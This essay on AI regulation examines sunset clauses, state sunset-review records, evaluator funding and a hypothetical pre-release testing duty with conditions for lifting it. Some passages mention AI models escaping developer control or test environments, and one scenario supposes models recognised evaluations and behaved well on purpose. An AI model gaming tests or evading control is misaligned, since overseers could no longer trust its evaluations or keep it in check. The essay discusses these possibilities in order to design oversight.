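A rule can also end while the danger remains. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and company safety policies, warns that a partial pause could collapse if developers found methods the law didn't cover, officials accepted safeguards that looked better than they were, or people decided that the advocates had "cried wolf". Extraordinarily fast progress could follow. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He recommends acting soon to preserve that ability, with measures that would require relatively little sacrifice now.

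The recent evidence from AI supports this worry at least as well as it supports the fear that restrictions would become permanent. Anthropic dropped its pledge when it could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risk was low. The pledge was voluntary and bound one company, but an expensive statute with no commercial defenders could fail for similar reasons. A few quiet years, an election or a recession might be enough to end it, even if the case for it hadn't weakened.

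Yandle's theory gives people who fear AI an uncomfortable reason to want bootleggers. Firms that profit from a rule could keep it in force through a period when the danger was real but not visible. But they would defend the rule just as hard if the danger had disappeared, and during such a period nobody could be sure whether it had.

Whether an AI rule lasted too long or ended too soon would depend partly on whether the firms it protects would lose more from repeal than they would save. It would also depend on whether any organised group is harmed by the rule and can see the harm, which is doubtful when the harm is that a model never came out. It would matter, too, whether advocates had said beforehand what evidence would change their minds, and whether someone who didn't profit from the answer could provide it. If nobody could agree on what the evidence showed, the result would depend on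 whether the law required action to keep the restriction or to end it.

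## Writing restrictions so that they can be lifted

A restriction normally stays in force until lawmakers repeal it, so its defenders only have to block a repeal bill. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so the defenders have to pass a bill to keep it. Firms that profit from the rule must then win a majority in a public vote, and campaigners who no longer believe in it can let it expire by doing nothing. The ethanol tax credit had an expiry date and lapsed, while the ethanol blending mandate had none and is still in force.

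The idea of a sunset clause is older than the term. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed abolishing every government agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002) repeats Douglas's recollection that President Roosevelt "would always roar with delight at that" and never did anything about it.

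A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still need. From 2007, federal rules required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme lapsed at its deadline. The chemicals were as dangerous as before, and the rules still had both moral support and the backing of the industry's main trade association.

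### The record of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group. By 1982, 36 states had one. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that a third of the states with such laws had acted to expand them. But by 1990, according to McMurtry, 12 of the 36 had stopped using theirs. The reasons included the cost of reviews, lobbying by the interests under review, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. The U.S. Senate passed a general sunset bill in 1978 by 87 votes to 1, but Congress never enacted one.

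In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21 per cent, and renewed nearly all the rest. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the boards or laws in their combined 48 reviews.

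Renewal was therefore the usual result, but it wasn't always automatic. Baugus and Bose examined an unscientific sample of 15 reports, of which seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations and five to renewal with no significant change. A state may also close a board but keep its rules, so the number of closures can overstate how many rules were lifted. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with electric current, and gave the work to a committee of the nursing board.

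A sunset review can take several hundred to several thousand hours of staff time. Texas, which people often cite as a success, estimated that between 1982 and 2001 its reviews saved or raised $42.50 for every dollar it spent on the commission that ran them. A Nevada study put the figure at $27 over the 27 years to 2009. These estimates rely on forecasts of what would have happened without the reviews, and the Texas commission, which the legislature nearly abolished in 1993, had a reason to make its work look worthwhile. Jonathan Waller, whom Baugus and Bose cite, compared states in 2009 and found that those with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

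Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early laws probably produced most of their gains at the start, when legislators cut the obvious waste. None of this evidence comes close to testing an AI rule, because many of the reviews concerned small boards, and few of those boards had defenders as rich as the leading labs.

### What renewal is worth to politicians

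Expiry dates give legislators something to offer firms in exchange for support. Fred McChesney, a legal scholar and economist, argued in 1987 that politicians can gain from threatening firms as well as from favouring them. A legislator proposes a costly rule, the firms that would suffer offer support, and the legislator drops the proposal. McChesney called this "rent extraction". It works best on firms that have already made investments they can't move or sell.

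If a law expires every few years, the firms it protects risk losing that protection each time. Suppose a licensing rule earns a lab an extra $100 million a year by shielding it from competition, and investors want a 10 per cent return. A permanent rule would be worth $1 billion to the lab. A four-year rule would be worth about $317 million, so the lab has less reason to lobby for it. But after four years, renewing the rule for another four is worth another $317 million, and the lab has to lobby again.

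Congress extended the tax credit for business research more than a dozen times between 1981 and 2015 before making it permanent. This fits McChesney's argument but doesn't prove extraction, because a short extension also looks cheaper than a permanent one in budget forecasts. Legislators may want leverage over officials as well as firms. The Mercatus Center, which published Baugus and Bose's study, describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's veto over an agency credible.

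Short renewal periods may even favour the bootleggers. A lab can afford to lobby every two years more easily than a campaign group can, and a group busy defending existing rules has less time to notice a bad clause in a new bill. Longer periods would reduce both problems but leave mistakes in place for longer.

### Reviews and movable thresholds

A scheduled review is a milder way to counter inertia. The rule stays in force, but someone must publish a judgement on whether it should, and legislators who ignore that judgement have to do so openly. A review is easier to ignore when no expiry date follows it. In Colorado, one does. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* explains that legislators must pass a bill to continue a regulatory agency's function, and that the agency otherwise gets a year to wind up.

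State sunset cycles typically run four to twelve years, which would be far too slow for AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) asks what might go wrong in 2027 even between two quarterly reports. A review can also fail because of who conducts it. Reviewers who hope for a job at a lab, or whose own institute would close if the rule ended, shouldn't decide whether to keep it.

Leicht describes pacing as choosing to go faster when security and society's defences are good and slower when they aren't. An agency that could raise or lower a threshold could make that choice without waiting for a new law. Bootleggers would also gain less from the rule. But the firms would lobby the agency all year round, and cautious officials would tend to tighten the threshold and leave it there. A drafter could counter this tendency by making every tightening expire after a year unless the agency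 publishes fresh reasons for it.

Measurable conditions for relaxing a duty mainly constrain the Baptists. If advocates agree in advance which results would justify lighter rules, they will find it harder to ask for different results later. The conditions also constrain the labs, which can't declare the problem solved based on a test they chose themselves.

The difficulty is measuring whether the conditions for lifting a restriction have been met. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depended. A badly chosen measure can also reward concealment. If a duty relaxes when labs report fewer escapes from test environments, each lab has a reason to underreport them. Mowshowitz similarly thinks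 a company could game its risk reports if it decided to. Surprise inspections would help, as would restoring the full duty for any lab that hid an incident.

### Small developers and the evaluators' pay

Large firms gain less from a rule that exempts small developers, but fewer companies then have a reason to seek its repeal. A small company might still build something dangerous, especially once training becomes cheaper. An exemption based on revenue therefore needs its own review, or it will eventually exclude developers that the law was meant to cover.

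Paying evaluators from a common fund changes *their* incentive, because an evaluator that an agency assigns and pays won't lose its contract for objecting to a model. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The second set of auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool alone.

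A common fund doesn't remove an evaluator's interest in keeping the rule, because the fund would close if the rule ended. One remedy is to promise evaluators payment for a year after the rule ends, so that they don't lose their income immediately if they honestly report that the danger is fading. Labs that dislike strict evaluators could also undermine the fund by lobbying to keep its budget small or trying to influence whoever assigns the work.

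### What the AI laws provide

The European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate review provisions of the main laws. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to report on how the whole act is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and if the Commission has designated the model individually, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years, but unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

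California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and developers. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. The law's main duties have no expiry date. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, because acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies" and waiting could leave people exposed. If so, legislators should be able to use the evidence to loosen the law as well as tighten it, and an annual recommendation about definitions gives them only a narrow way to do so.

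New York's RAISE Act assigns oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. A report can prompt legislators to reconsider a duty but can't end it. The auditors required by Illinois SB 315 will check whether individual developers follow the rules, which doesn't show whether the rules are still worth having.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirror existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. Duties that require so little of firms could easily outlast their purpose, although they would do little harm if they did.

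Some federal proposals plan for permanent oversight from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make frontier developers submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials given that task are unlikely to conclude that permanent oversight is unnecessary. The FRONTIER Act does include a useful check, since it would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether the AI audit industry was still independent of the labs (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

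Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to lengthen than to shorten. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage that would let a qualified agency "increase it substantially" from the initial 60–90 days. The passage doesn't specify who could shorten the wait, or on what evidence. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, wants a longer wait. His group's model predicts that the proposed one would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

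The omission may reflect how early the proposal is, since Amodei calls it "an early outline" of legislation. His principle on pacing does let a developer earn a model's release, because regulators would block a model above a capability threshold only if its safety hadn't improved to match. But an agency would set those thresholds, and Diario TI points out that the essay suggests no values. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is easier to undo, because Amodei presents it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

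### A testing duty with an exit

Suppose Congress passed the following rule at the end of 2027. The numbers are invented except for the two financial limits, which come from Anthropic's June framework.

- Trigger: A developer that earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, must give evaluators 30 days with a new model before releasing it. This applies only if the model beats every earlier one on the agency's published tests of dangerous abilities.
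- Reviewer: Each year, a panel of five scientists with no financial ties to developers or evaluators decides whether two conditions held. Evaluators must have tried and failed to defeat the safeguards of every model they tested, and surprise inspections must have found no model that escaped its developer's control.
- Default: If four members find that both conditions held two years running, evaluators test only one new model in four. If four find that the danger has grown, the agency may double the testing period for a year. Otherwise nothing changes.
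- Date: The duty ends on 31 December 2032 unless Congress renews it. If four members find in 2032 that a condition failed, it continues until the end of 2034, and after that only a vote can save it.

Developers would pay for the evaluators through a fund, each contributing the same share of its AI revenue, and the agency would assign the work. Thirty days is within the range already being discussed. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, one Senate bill would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release, while an executive order set up voluntary testing of up to 30 days. The drafter could borrow the definition of "dangerous" from the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's leaked draft. The duty produces only a report, so a power to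 block models would need its own clause.

In the first scenario, the danger grows. In 2029 evaluators defeat a new model's safeguards and get real help with making a pathogen. Four panel members agree that the danger has grown, and the agency doubles the testing period to 60 days for 2030. It must ask the panel again before keeping the longer period for 2031. If the safeguards still fail in 2032, the duty continues until 2034 even if Congress is deadlocked. It could then lapse while it is still needed, as the chemical plant rules did. A drafter who fears a lapse more than permanence could let the panel extend the duty repeatedly, but five appointees could then keep it in force indefinitely.

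If the danger fades instead, both conditions might hold in 2028 and 2029. From 2030, a developer that releases four covered models a year would then need to have only one of them tested, and the duty would expire at the end of 2032. Evaluators would lose most of their work, though the fund could pay them for another year. Advocates who accepted the conditions in 2027 would have little basis for objecting. A lab that had come to like the rule would need majorities in both houses to keep it. It might get them, because one Congress can't stop the next from renewing a rule for bad reasons.

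Disputed evidence is harder to handle. Suppose no evaluator can defeat the safeguards, but two of the five members think the models recognised the tests and behaved well on purpose. The other three votes aren't enough to relax the duty, so full testing continues for five years, until 2032, and then ends even if the members still disagree.

The panel could at least make the dispute more precise. If the duty costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, testing is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. One member might think it lowers the chance by 1 point and another by 0.01 points. They would still vote differently, but Congress would know how far apart their estimates were and that they weren't arguing about the price of the tests.
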